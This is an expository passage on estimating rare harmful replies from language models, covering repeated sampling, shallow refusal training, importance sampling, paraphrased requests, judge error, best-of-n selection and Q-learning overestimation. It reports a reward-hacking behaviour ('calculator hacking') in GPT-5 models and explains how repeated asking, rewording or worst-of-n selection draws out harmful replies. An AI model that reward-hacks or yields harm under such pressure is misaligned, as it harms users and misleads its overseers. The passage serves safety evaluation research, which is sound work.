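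The number of samples also affects which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied under greedy decoding. With few samples per request, Llama gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen did, but after 1,000 samples it gave them to more. This kind of reversal can happen when one model often gives harmful replies to a few requests and another rarely gives them but could do so for many. Suppose Model C gives a harmful reply half the time to 5 requests out of 100 and never to the rest, while Model D gives one with probability 0.001 to all 100. With one sample per request, Model C gives harmful replies to 2.5 requests on average and Model D to 0.1. With 1,000 samples, the averages are about 5 for Model C and 63 for Model D.

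Model C is still 25 times as likely to do harm in any single reply, so the table's last column doesn't measure the rate of harm. A request with a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply has a 63% chance of counting toward that column. The column is most relevant to someone who keeps asking until the model complies. The probability of harm in a single reply matters more to a developer worried about average harm across ordinary users.

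### Why a refusal can fail at random

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, which may explain how such tails arise. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for instance, began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

These openings account for much of the models' safe behavior. When Qi and colleagues started a base model's reply with a few words of refusal, the model usually continued safely, even though it had no safety training. The rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for the Llama base model, depending on the opening, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma-7B. Training can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than how to begin a reply. Qi and colleagues also compared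 the next-token probabilities of base and safety-trained models at each position in a set of harmful answers, and found that they differed far more over the first few tokens than later.

They trace this pattern to the training data. People who write example answers for a model to imitate don't write ones that start helping with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, once nearly all of the model's replies begin with a refusal, training rarely includes replies that open differently. The training signal therefore fades for whatever follows those other openings, the same problem described in the case for tail limits.

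Repeated sampling then exposes whatever training left unchanged. If a model fails to open with a refusal in one of every 1,000 samples, and half of those replies are harmful, the probability of a harmful reply is one in 2,000. An example from Angell and colleagues fits this account. When asked about fake identity documents, Llama-3.1-8B refused in one reply, which began "I can't provide information". Another reply began "I can provide you with general information", and the judge scored it 0.75.

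Qi and colleagues trained models on examples that begin with harmful text and then switch to a refusal. This changed the models' probabilities further into the reply and made them more resistant to several ways of eliciting harmful replies, including repeated sampling. Ordinary training had constrained little more than the choice of opening, while the new training also constrained what followed a lower-ranked opening. But the models were Llama 2 and the first generation of Gemma, and Angell and colleagues didn't test whether the same mechanism produced the tails of their newer models.

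### Importance sampling

Counting harmful replies is a poor way to measure rare harm. If 10 of 10,000 replies are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the true probability is about 0.05% to 0.18%.

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples with importance sampling, the reweighting method that RePULSe also uses. They draw replies from a proposal, here an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful replies much more often, and then correct for the difference. Let p(x) be the probability that the tested model gives reply x, and q(x) the probability that the proposal gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge calls the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. After k draws from the proposal,

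estimated probability of harm = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

The proposal produces a harmful reply x with probability q(x), so weighting that reply by p(x)/q(x) makes its average contribution p(x), its probability under the tested model. On average, the estimate therefore equals the tested model's total probability of giving a harmful reply.

Suppose Agent 1 gives a harmful reply with probability 0.001. Importance sampling can estimate this probability by drawing from a proposal distribution that gives the same reply half the time, and weighting each harmful draw by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 250 of 500 draws are harmful, so the estimate is about 250 × 0.002/500 = 0.001, with a typical error of about 4.5% of the true value. With 500 draws from Agent 1 itself, the typical error is about 141%, and there is a 61% chance of seeing no harmful reply.

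On the StrongREJECT requests, 1,000 draws from the proposal generally gave estimates close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting, and that 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability around one in 10,000. They also used the method on harmless but leading questions to estimate how often two of the models invented facts or told users what they wanted to hear. The advantage over counting was largest when the misbehavior was rarest.

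The method can fail badly if the proposal almost never produces one form of harm. Suppose Agent 1's harmful reply comes in two versions, each with probability 0.0005. The proposal produces the first version in half of its draws and the second only once in a million. In 500 draws, the second version almost never appears, so the estimate comes out at about 0.0005, half the true value. It does appear in about one of every 2,000 attempts, with a weight of 500, and the estimate then jumps above 100%. These rare jumps make the estimate correct on average, but a single estimate will almost always be too low.

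Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, identify this as a central difficulty in designing proposals for language models. They tested another importance-sampling method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they had estimated independently, some as low as one in a billion. With GPT-2 and 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for the rarest events fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average across events. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion. But a computer can check many of these events exactly, such as whether certain tokens appeared, and harm is much harder to judge.

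### Rewording the request

All these measurements hold the wording of a request fixed, though users vary it. Angell and colleagues used another model, Grok-3, to rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewrites generally kept the meaning, yet the estimated probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the most harmful rewrite raised Llama-3.1-8B's probability from about one in 8 million to 28%, and Phi-4's from about one in a million to 19%.

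The most extreme starting values are uncertain because Angell and colleagues could compare their estimates with only 10,000 ordinary samples, too few to confirm a probability of one in 8 million. The highest of 25 noisy estimates also tends to be too high, a bias called the optimizer's curse. A further test avoids both problems by using fresh, ordinary samples. For 100 of the requests, they drew 100 replies to the original wording and 100 to the rewrite with the highest estimate.

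| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, original wording | Requests with a harmful reply, riskiest rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

This is evidence that distribution shift, a difference between the requests in a test and the ones users send, can do a lot of damage. A developer might bring the tail probability for one wording below one in a million and still see frequent failures on a close paraphrase. Limits on tail probability therefore have to cover a population of requests, and checking them requires a good sample of that population.

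Risk can be predictable across a population even when it varies wildly between individual requests. Let F(t) be the share of requests in a test with a harm probability of at most t. The chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds t is

1 − F(t)ⁿ.

If one test request in 1,000 has a harm probability above 10%, the chance of meeting at least one such request among 1,000 new ones is 63%. Angell and colleagues used this formula to predict the worst cases among 70% of their 7,725 rewrites from the other 30%, and the predictions were close. The random split made this a fairly easy check, since it would put rewrites of the same request in both groups. The formula also can't estimate the chance of meeting a request riskier than any in the test, because F(t) is then 1 and the predicted chance is zero.

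### Forecasting rare behavior from small tests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to extend such predictions beyond the riskiest request in a test. For each request, they measured the probability that the model shows the unwanted behavior. Let Q(n) be the level that only one request in n reaches. Q(1,000), for example, marks the riskiest 0.1% of requests and is roughly the highest probability to expect among 1,000 of them. They found that for large n, the negative logarithm of Q(n) roughly follows a power law:

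−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−c)

C and c are positive constants, fitted to the ten riskiest requests in the test. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose Q(n) is one in a million at n = 100 and one in 10,000 at n = 1,000. In base-10 logarithms, −log Q(n) has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. Two more tenfold increases bring it to about 2.67 and then 1.78, so the forecast for Q(n) is 0.2% at n = 10,000 and 1.7% at n = 100,000. A test of 1,000 requests could therefore indicate that a large deployment will include a much riskier request, even if no request in the test produced a harmful reply more than once in several thousand attempts. The power law comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

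Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 automatically written requests for each. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the misses must have been large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the whole test set instead of its riskiest requests, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also made the more dangerous mistake, forecasting too low, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

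In most of these tests, the "behavior" was one fixed sentence containing harmful instructions. A computer can calculate that sentence's probability in a single pass, but a model can give the same instructions in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies to each request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether a telltale keyword appeared. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. But 500 samples can't reliably reveal a behavior with a probability below 0.2%, so this result concerns fairly common failures. The researchers also forecast how often system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, again with small errors.

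Like Chen and colleagues' guarantee for filters, the forecasts can fail against attackers, because they assume that test and deployment requests come from the same population. The largest simulated deployments had 500,000 requests, far fewer than a popular chatbot receives, and the fit uses only ten data points. The method is more useful for warning of risk than for certifying that a model is safe. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly use 100 attempts at each request to predict how many requests would yield harm within 1,000 attempts.

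### How much depends on the judge

These results depend on automatic judges because nobody can read millions of replies. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the choice of judge can matter. They sampled 100 replies from Llama 2-7B to each of 50 unaltered harmful requests, at temperature 0.8, and counted the requests with at least one "successful" reply.

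| What counted as success | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| A reply without any phrase from a list of refusals | 100% |
| A high risk score from a classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| A high score from a larger language model applying StrongREJECT's criteria | 50% |
| The judgment of a person reading the replies, informally | about 42% |

Some replies that passed the first test were incoherent text that merely contained words from the request. The hand estimate is rough because it rests on one person's judgment, but it suggests that the model gave harmful replies to a large minority of requests and that the two looser judges considerably overstated the problem.

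Sampling more replies per request raises the chance that a judge will wrongly flag at least one as harmful, just as it raises the chance of getting a harmful reply. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that, if the judge's mistakes are independent, an error rate of 1% leads to a false alarm on 39.5% of requests after 50 replies. With 10,000 replies per request, as in Angell and colleagues' experiment, a judge with an error rate of one in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests even if the model never produced a harmful reply.

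Angell and colleagues' table limits how much the judge's false alarms could explain. Even if every harmful reply from Olmo-3-7B were a false alarm, the judge's error rate on that model would be only about one in 50,000. The same rate on Llama-3.1-8B would account for about 18% of requests, well short of 74%. This argument isn't conclusive, because the judge may make more mistakes on one model's replies than on another's. False alarms could distort the very small probabilities more, since an estimate of one in 10 million is meaningful only if the judge almost never mistakes an ordinary refusal for harm.

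In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) found a similar mixture of real variation and measurement noise. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters responded to 876 harmful requests 20 times each, at temperatures from 0 to 1, and a judge labeled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of requests. Even at temperature 0, where the replies should be identical, the label changed for 5% to 12% of requests. Larsen attributes this to tiny rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistency in the judge.

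Labels also varied more on some topics than on others. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% had unstable labels, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A count of requests that sometimes succeed can therefore consist largely of borderline cases. Higher temperatures made the labels less stable, but full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, perhaps because the replies were less coherent. In the earlier example of Agent 1, raising the temperature only shifted probability among three complete replies, but in a real model it can also make a harmful reply incoherent.

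### What a clean test shows

A test with no harmful replies is weak evidence against rare harm, because a model with a low but nonzero rate of harmful replies would usually produce the same result. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often this would happen on several benchmarks, including the 313-request StrongREJECT, assuming independent replies.

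| True rate of harm | Chance that 313 replies include no harm | Replies needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.3% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 73.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 299,572 |

If none of 313 sampled replies is harmful, we can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful replies is below about 1%. Kaur argues that such tests are informative about common kinds of harm, and that developers should report this upper bound instead of saying they observed no harm. But a 1% bound is of little use to a service that handles a million requests a day, because it still allows up to 10,000 harmful replies daily.

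In practice the bound is weaker still, because benchmark requests are rarely independent. Writers often write them in groups from a shared template, and a model that refuses one request in a group will probably refuse the others. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 313 requests provide about as much information as 92 independent ones.

Another problem is that a rate per prompt doesn't measure how often the individual replies users receive are harmful. In Kaur's example, from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, the company sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and reported four cases in which a reply was more harmful than a standard refusal. The card doesn't give the total number of harmful replies.

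### Evidence from larger models

Angell and colleagues tested fairly small models that answer without first writing out their reasoning, in single-turn conversations. Their method could in principle extend to reasoning models by weighting the reasoning and the answer together while judging only the answer. But Yang and colleagues explain that long outputs make the weights less stable, because each weight is a product of ratios, one per token. If the proposal's probability is 1% too low at each of 1,000 tokens, the errors multiply to a factor of more than 20,000.

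OpenAI has tested how well a frontier model's rates of misbehavior can be forecast before its release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had each new model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations, and later compared the rates of misbehavior with those in actual use. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four deployments of reasoning models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. Across 20 kinds of misbehavior, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate that the same automatic graders later found in use.

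The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live system. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, but they were more accurate for most of the behaviors whose rates changed substantially.

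These results show that rare misbehavior persists in much more capable models, but they don't show how often any one request would produce it in 10,000 attempts. The study averages over conversations, so it can't distinguish a few requests that often produce misbehavior from many that rarely do. Its threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehavior was about 0.003% of traffic, or one reply in 33,000. A behavior just below that threshold could occur almost 30,000 times in a billion replies.

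According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), this kind of simulation loses resolution as events become rarer. The paper estimates tails for ten open-weight models and two frontier models, but it measures extreme consumption of computing resources, not harmful replies.

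## What choosing the best of several samples draws out

The rates of harm under plain sampling apply when the user receives whatever reply the model draws. Many systems instead draw several replies and keep one. The simplest method, best-of-n, has three steps:

1. The model draws n responses to the same prompt, independently of one another.
2. A scorer, usually a reward model, gives each response a number.
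3. The system returns the response with the highest number and discards the rest.

The model doesn't change. Its probability ranking affects which responses become candidates, and the scorer's value ranking determines which candidate the user sees. A mistake in either ranking can therefore do harm unless the other ranking makes up for it.

### How the scorer changes the rate of harm

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each outcome when no two responses have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than response y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of n draws scores no higher than y only if all n of them do, which has probability F(y)ⁿ. So

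probability that best-of-n returns y = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

Agent 1 from the earlier example refuses with probability 0.95, replies vaguely with probability 0.049 and gives the harmful reply with probability 0.001. The table shows how often the user would receive the harmful reply under three scorers.

| Scorer's order, best to worst | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, vague, refusal | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 23% |
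| Vague, harmful, refusal | 0.1% | 0.34% | 0.75% | 0.00006% |
| Refusal, vague, harmful | 0.1% | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 10⁴⁸ | 1 in 10⁷⁶⁸ |

A scorer that wrongly ranks the harmful reply first returns it whenever it appears among the candidates. With 16 draws, the probability of that is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6%. A scorer that ranks it last returns it only if all 16 draws are harmful. If the scorer ranks it in the middle, the risk rises with the number of draws and then falls, because 256 draws almost always include a vague reply that is ranked higher.

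The worst order in the table is not far-fetched. A scorer that looks only at helpfulness might well prefer a harmful reply, which does what the user asked, to a refusal. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, tested the effect of adding a penalty for harm. They had Llama-3.2-3B draw 20 replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest value of

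helpfulness score − λ × harm score.

With λ = 0, the average harm score of the chosen replies was −3.50, where lower means safer. It fell to −4.13 with λ at about 0.6 and to −4.52 with λ at about 17. No value of λ could bring it to −5, because the scorer can only choose among replies the model generates.

When separate reward and harm models graded the results on 1,024 prompts, selecting by helpfulness alone produced very harmful replies, while a λ of 0.6 gave the best balance. But GPT-4o-mini's ratings differed little between the settings. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini mostly rated overall quality, because its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models. This explanation is reasonable, but the size of the safety gain remains uncertain.

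### How far best-of-n moves the original model

Researchers often measure the change in a model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response that the new policy gives, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average over the new policy's responses. A small divergence suggests that the model has kept most of its original abilities. For best-of-n, with natural logarithms, the divergence is at most

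log n − (n − 1)/n.

Let a response's rank u be the probability that it outscores a fresh draw from the original model. If every response is very unlikely, the ranks of ordinary draws are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by n × uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1) log u over the winning responses. The average of log u for the highest of n such ranks is −1/n, which gives the formula log n − (n − 1)/n.

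Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound, because a model that draws the same response several times has fewer distinct responses to choose from. With two equally likely responses, for instance, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when repeated draws are very unlikely, as they are for long texts.

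For n = 16 the bound is about 1.84, but a bound on an average shift says little about rare outcomes. Suppose a harmful reply has probability α before selection and η after it. By a two-outcome formula that appears in *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models to reason about mathematics, the divergence must be at least

η log(η/α) + (1 − η) log((1 − η)/(1 − α)).

Raising the probability from 0.1% to 1.6% requires a divergence of only 0.029, less than 2% of the bound, because the reply is still rare and contributes little to the average. A policy that used the full 1.84 to make one harmful reply more likely could raise its probability from one in a million to about 17%.

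Best-of-16 can't do that, because it never makes any response more than 16 times as likely, so a one-in-a-million response becomes at most 16 in a million. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds on the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that can put increasing weight on the largest increases in probability. As that weight grows, the bounds for n = 16 rise from the KL value of 1.84 toward 2.77, the logarithm of 16. For someone worried about rare harm, the sixteenfold limit is much more useful than the KL bound.

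### Why more samples can make results worse

If the scorer were perfect, drawing more samples could only help. With an imperfect scorer, extra samples also worsen the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the top score to be an overestimate. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an artificial example. Each draw has a 96% chance of producing one of sixteen ordinary options, with average qualities from 0.55 to 0.85, and a 4% chance of producing one of eight poor ones, with average qualities from 0.05 to 0.25. The scorer overrates each poor option by 0.65, so two of them outscore everything else. Calculated from these settings, the average quality of the chosen option is about 0.68 for a single draw, 0.75 for the best of eight and 0.29 for the best of 256.

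They found a milder version of the same pattern on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. As n grew, the scorer's rating of the chosen answers kept rising while their accuracy peaked and then fell.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the pattern mathematically. Let ε² be the scorer's average squared error on ordinary draws from the model. Leaving out constants, they show that once n is large enough, best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy's average true reward by at most

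R × C × log(R/ε)/n + √(n × ε²).

Here R is the maximum reward, and C measures how far the comparison policy's responses are from those the original model tends to give. The first term shrinks as n grows because a good response becomes more likely to appear among the candidates. The second term grows because best-of-n can make the responses that the scorer misjudges up to n times as likely, which can multiply the average squared error by up to n.

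Huang and colleagues also prove that the loss does grow this way in some cases. The damage comes from responses that the original model rarely produces. Even with the ideal n, the worst-case loss is on the order of ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves a loss on the order of ε. If ε is 0.001 and everything else stays fixed, these losses are roughly 0.01 and 0.001.

#### A pessimistic alternative

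Their own method, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how strongly a high score can favor a response. It draws a batch of responses and gives each one the weight

max(0, (score − t)/β),

where t is a threshold that makes the weights average 1 and β controls the degree of caution. It then goes through the responses and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, returning the first one it accepts. No weight can be much larger than R/β, so there is a limit on how much more likely any response can become, even with unlimited samples.

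Suppose a harmful reply has probability 0.001 and the scorer gives it 1, while every other reply scores 0.5. With β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.4005 and the harmful reply's weight is about 6. The pessimistic method would return it about 0.6% of the time, provided the batch is large enough to estimate the threshold well. Best-of-n would return it 1.6% of the time with 16 draws and 63% with 1,000. The pessimistic method therefore limits the damage from a bad scorer, but it still makes the harmful reply about six times as likely as it was before selection.

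Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on math and science questions with up to 8,192 samples each. These are the results on GSM8K for Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with four scorers.

| Scorer | Parameters | Change in accuracy, best-of-8,192 | Change in accuracy, pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
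| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism clearly helped with the weakest scorer and made little or no difference with the two strongest. The comparison also somewhat favors the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues report its results at the best value of β but did not tune n for best-of-n.

Another remedy is to tune n with evidence about real outcomes. Schweisthal and colleagues estimate how much each candidate n improves on a single draw, subtract a margin for uncertainty, and pick the n with the largest remaining gain. If no gain remains, the system goes back to n = 1. This requires records of how good past responses were. The method protects average quality, so it could approve an n that improves most replies but makes a few much worse.

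### Why win rate gives a kinder verdict

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method that selects from samples, apart from a logarithmic factor. This need not contradict Huang and colleagues, because Sriraman and Block measure both success and the scorer's error differently. They measure success by win rate, the probability that a judge with the true preferences would prefer the chosen response to an ordinary draw from the original model, with ties counting as half. They measure the scorer's error as the share of pairs of ordinary draws on which it disagrees with that judge.

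Both results hold because one concerns average reward and the other concerns win rate. The worst cases for average reward depend on a small set of improbable responses whose rewards the scorer gets badly wrong. Those responses can change the average a great deal, but they enter few comparisons, and a comparison records only which response was better. Suppose best-of-16 improves on an ordinary reply by 1 point 98.4% of the time and gives a disastrous reply the other 1.6% of the time. Its win rate is 98.4% whether the disastrous reply is worse by 2 points or by 1,000, but the average reward rises by 0.95 points in the first case and falls by about 15 in the second.

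Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is often the better measure, because developers train reward models on comparisons and seldom have meaningful numerical rewards. Their argument is good for comparing everyday answers but poor for judging safety, where the main concern is the difference between a slightly worse answer and a catastrophic one. When each response is simply right or wrong, the two measures agree, and tuned best-of-n does well on both.

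Neither paper recommends raising the number of samples indefinitely. Sriraman and Block propose drawing N samples, keeping the top 1/M of them by score and returning one of those at random. With M = 16, a harmful reply that has probability 0.001 and the highest score would reach the user about 1.6% of the time even if the system drew 10,000 samples, whereas best-of-10,000 would return it almost every time.

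### Training a model for the selection step

The methods so far leave the model as it is. If developers know that users will see only the best of several samples, they can also train the model with that in mind. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, prove that for any such selection procedure, the best model is the solution to the usual training problem, with its KL penalty, under a suitably transformed reward. Their practical method has three steps:

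1. Draw 100 responses to each training prompt from the reference model, and replace a new response's reward with the share of the 100 that it beats. This gives a rank u between 0 and 1.
2. Apply a transformation Φ(u) that suits the selection procedure.
3. Run ordinary reinforcement learning with Φ(u) as the reward.

For best-of-N, they derive

Φ(u) = −N² ∫ F(v)ᴺ⁻¹ vᴺ⁻¹ dv, with v running from u to 1,

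where F(v) is the probability that the new model's response has a rank of at most v. The new model depends on Φ and Φ depends on the new model, so they alternate between the two equations until both hold.

Before training, F(v) = v, so by the formula Φ rises at a rate of N² × u²ᴺ⁻². For N = 4, a small improvement in rank near u = 0.9 raises the reward about 530,000 times as much as the same improvement near u = 0.1. The reward is almost the same for all of the worst responses, so training leaves their odds relative to one another close to what they were in the reference model.

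Balashankar and colleagues also consider the worst of N samples, which is what an attacker gets by asking repeatedly and keeping the most harmful reply. The formula then uses 1 − v and 1 − F(v) in place of v and F(v). Nearly all the reward comes from improving the worst responses, and the order among the best ones matters little. In simulations, the simpler functions e^(10u) for best-of-4 and −e^(−10u) for worst-of-4 did almost as well as the exact solutions.

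They tested these functions on PaLM-2 S, a Google language model, and measured win rates against the reference model after applying the same selection procedure to both. Compared with the best existing method, the new one raised best-of-4 win rates by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summarizing Reddit posts. It raised the worst-of-4 win rate on harmlessness by up to 5%.

These gains are modest, and they were measured with a larger reward model that agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time. A better worst-of-4 win rate is also weak evidence about harmful replies as rare as one in 1,000.

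### When the selection procedure changes

A model trained for one selection procedure may later be used with another, but small changes seem to matter little. Balashankar and colleagues found that e^(5u) worked better for best-of-2 and e^(10u) for best-of-4, but that both beat the older methods on helpfulness at every N they tried, up to 32.

Replacing a good scorer with no scorer, or with an attacker, is a much bigger change. Two hypothetical models, E and F, can each give an excellent, an acceptable or a harmful reply. The probabilities of these replies are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 for Model E, and 0.05, 0.949 and 0.001 for Model F.

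| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent reply, best-of-16 with a reliable scorer | 99.7% | 56% |
| Harmful reply, best-of-16 with a reliable scorer | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10⁴⁸ |
| Harmful reply, single sample | 10% | 0.1% |
| Harmful reply, worst of 16 | 81% | 1.6% |

A developer who tests only the complete system would choose Model E, and would be right as long as the scorer stays in place. If the developer later draws a single sample to save money, one in ten of Model E's replies will be harmful. If the developer publishes the weights, users can remove the scorer or replace it with one that favors harmful replies.

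What training should constrain therefore depends on how the system will select among samples. If a reliable scorer puts acceptable replies first and nobody can remove it, harmful replies can be fairly common among the samples, as long as acceptable ones appear often enough. If the scorer is unreliable, training has to ensure that the model rarely produces the replies the scorer overrates. If an attacker keeps the worst sample, any harmful reply could be the one the attacker uses.

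Even if a developer doesn't know which rule will pick from n samples, the probability of a harmful reply is at most n times the probability in a single draw, because the rule can return a harmful reply only if at least one sample is harmful. With 16 samples and an untrusted scorer, keeping the probability of harm below one in a million requires a single-draw probability of about one in 16 million. This bound is the strongest argument for limiting the tail probability directly, but it assumes that the single-draw probability stays the same, and a higher temperature or a reworded request can raise it.

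## Planning agents and the values of actions they never take

Unlike best-of-n, which scores existing responses, a planning agent has to score actions before it sees their results. For each action a available in a situation s, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it will collect if it takes a now and chooses well afterwards. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, learns these estimates from experience. After each action, the agent computes

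target = reward received + γ × highest estimate among the next actions,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It then moves its estimate for the action it took a small step toward the target. It gets no direct evidence about the actions it passed over. If the agent follows its own estimates, it tends to correct an overrated action by trying it and receiving less reward than predicted. An underrated action can stay underrated indefinitely, which is one reason learning agents try some actions at random.

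An overrated action can also go uncorrected if a human demonstrator or a search procedure picks the actions. Its estimated value still affects what the agent learns, because the learning target uses the highest estimate for the next state, even if the agent never takes that action.

### Why the highest estimate is too high

The target has a built-in bias, which van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, calculate for a simple case. Suppose m actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimates are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. The highest error is below x only if all m errors are, which has probability ((1 + x)/2)ᵐ. Averaging over this distribution gives

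average overestimate = (m − 1)/(m + 1).

The m errors divide the interval from −1 to 1 into m + 1 gaps with an average length of 2/(m + 1), so the highest error is on average 2/(m + 1) below 1. The formula gives an average overestimate of 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten.

If the errors cancel out exactly across the m actions and their average square is C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), whether or not the errors are random.

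This is the optimizer's curse, but here the inflated estimate becomes a training target for the previous action. With ten actions, γ = 0.9 and fresh errors of the same size at every step, the targets would end up about 7.4 too high. If every estimate rose equally, the ranking would stay the same and the agent would lose nothing. In practice the errors differ between actions, so they change which action ranks first.

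Van Hasselt and colleagues looked for this bias in DQN, a neural network that learned to play Atari games from the screen. It overestimated values in all 49 games they tested. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell as its estimates rose sharply. Their remedy, Double DQN, picks the next action with one set of network weights and evaluates it with an older copy, so an error in one set is less likely to affect both the choice and its estimated value. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, the median score rose from 93.5% to 114.7%. Asterix rose from 70% to 180%, though Centipede fell from 63% to 21%.

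These results count against one version of the choice-only view, because an error in the value of an action the agent never takes can spread to earlier situations and change what the agent chooses in them.

### Cliff walking

Even perfectly accurate values can be dangerous if they are calculated for a different selection rule from the one the agent uses. In a standard textbook example, an agent crosses a grid from one bottom corner to the other, and the squares between the corners are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. It takes its highest-valued action 90% of the time and otherwise moves in a random direction.

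Q-learning finds the shortest route, which runs along the edge. Its target is calculated as if the agent will take the highest-valued action at every later step, and this route is best for an agent that never slips. But this agent sometimes does. If the route has ten steps along the edge, each with a 2.5% chance of a fall, the agent has about a 22% chance of falling during the walk. Falls then lower its average score by about 22 points, far more than a detour of a few squares would.

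Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the value of the next action the agent actually takes, even when that action is random. It learns a longer route away from the edge and collects more reward during training. If the random moves gradually stopped, both algorithms would settle on the edge route.

The Q-learning agent ranks stepping off the cliff last, but it still falls because it sometimes moves at random, regardless of that ranking. A softmax over the values at temperature 1 would almost never pick an action worth about 100 points less than the best. A developer can therefore prevent most falls by calculating values for the rule the agent actually uses to choose actions, or by choosing a rule that uses the lower part of the ranking.

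### Holding untried actions below a demonstrated one

An agent that learns from demonstrations sees only the actions that the demonstrator took. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, explain that ordinary Q-learning on such data moves values toward the highest estimate of an untried action, which has no evidence behind it, and then spreads the error through the network. They added a penalty that pushes every other action below the demonstrated one:

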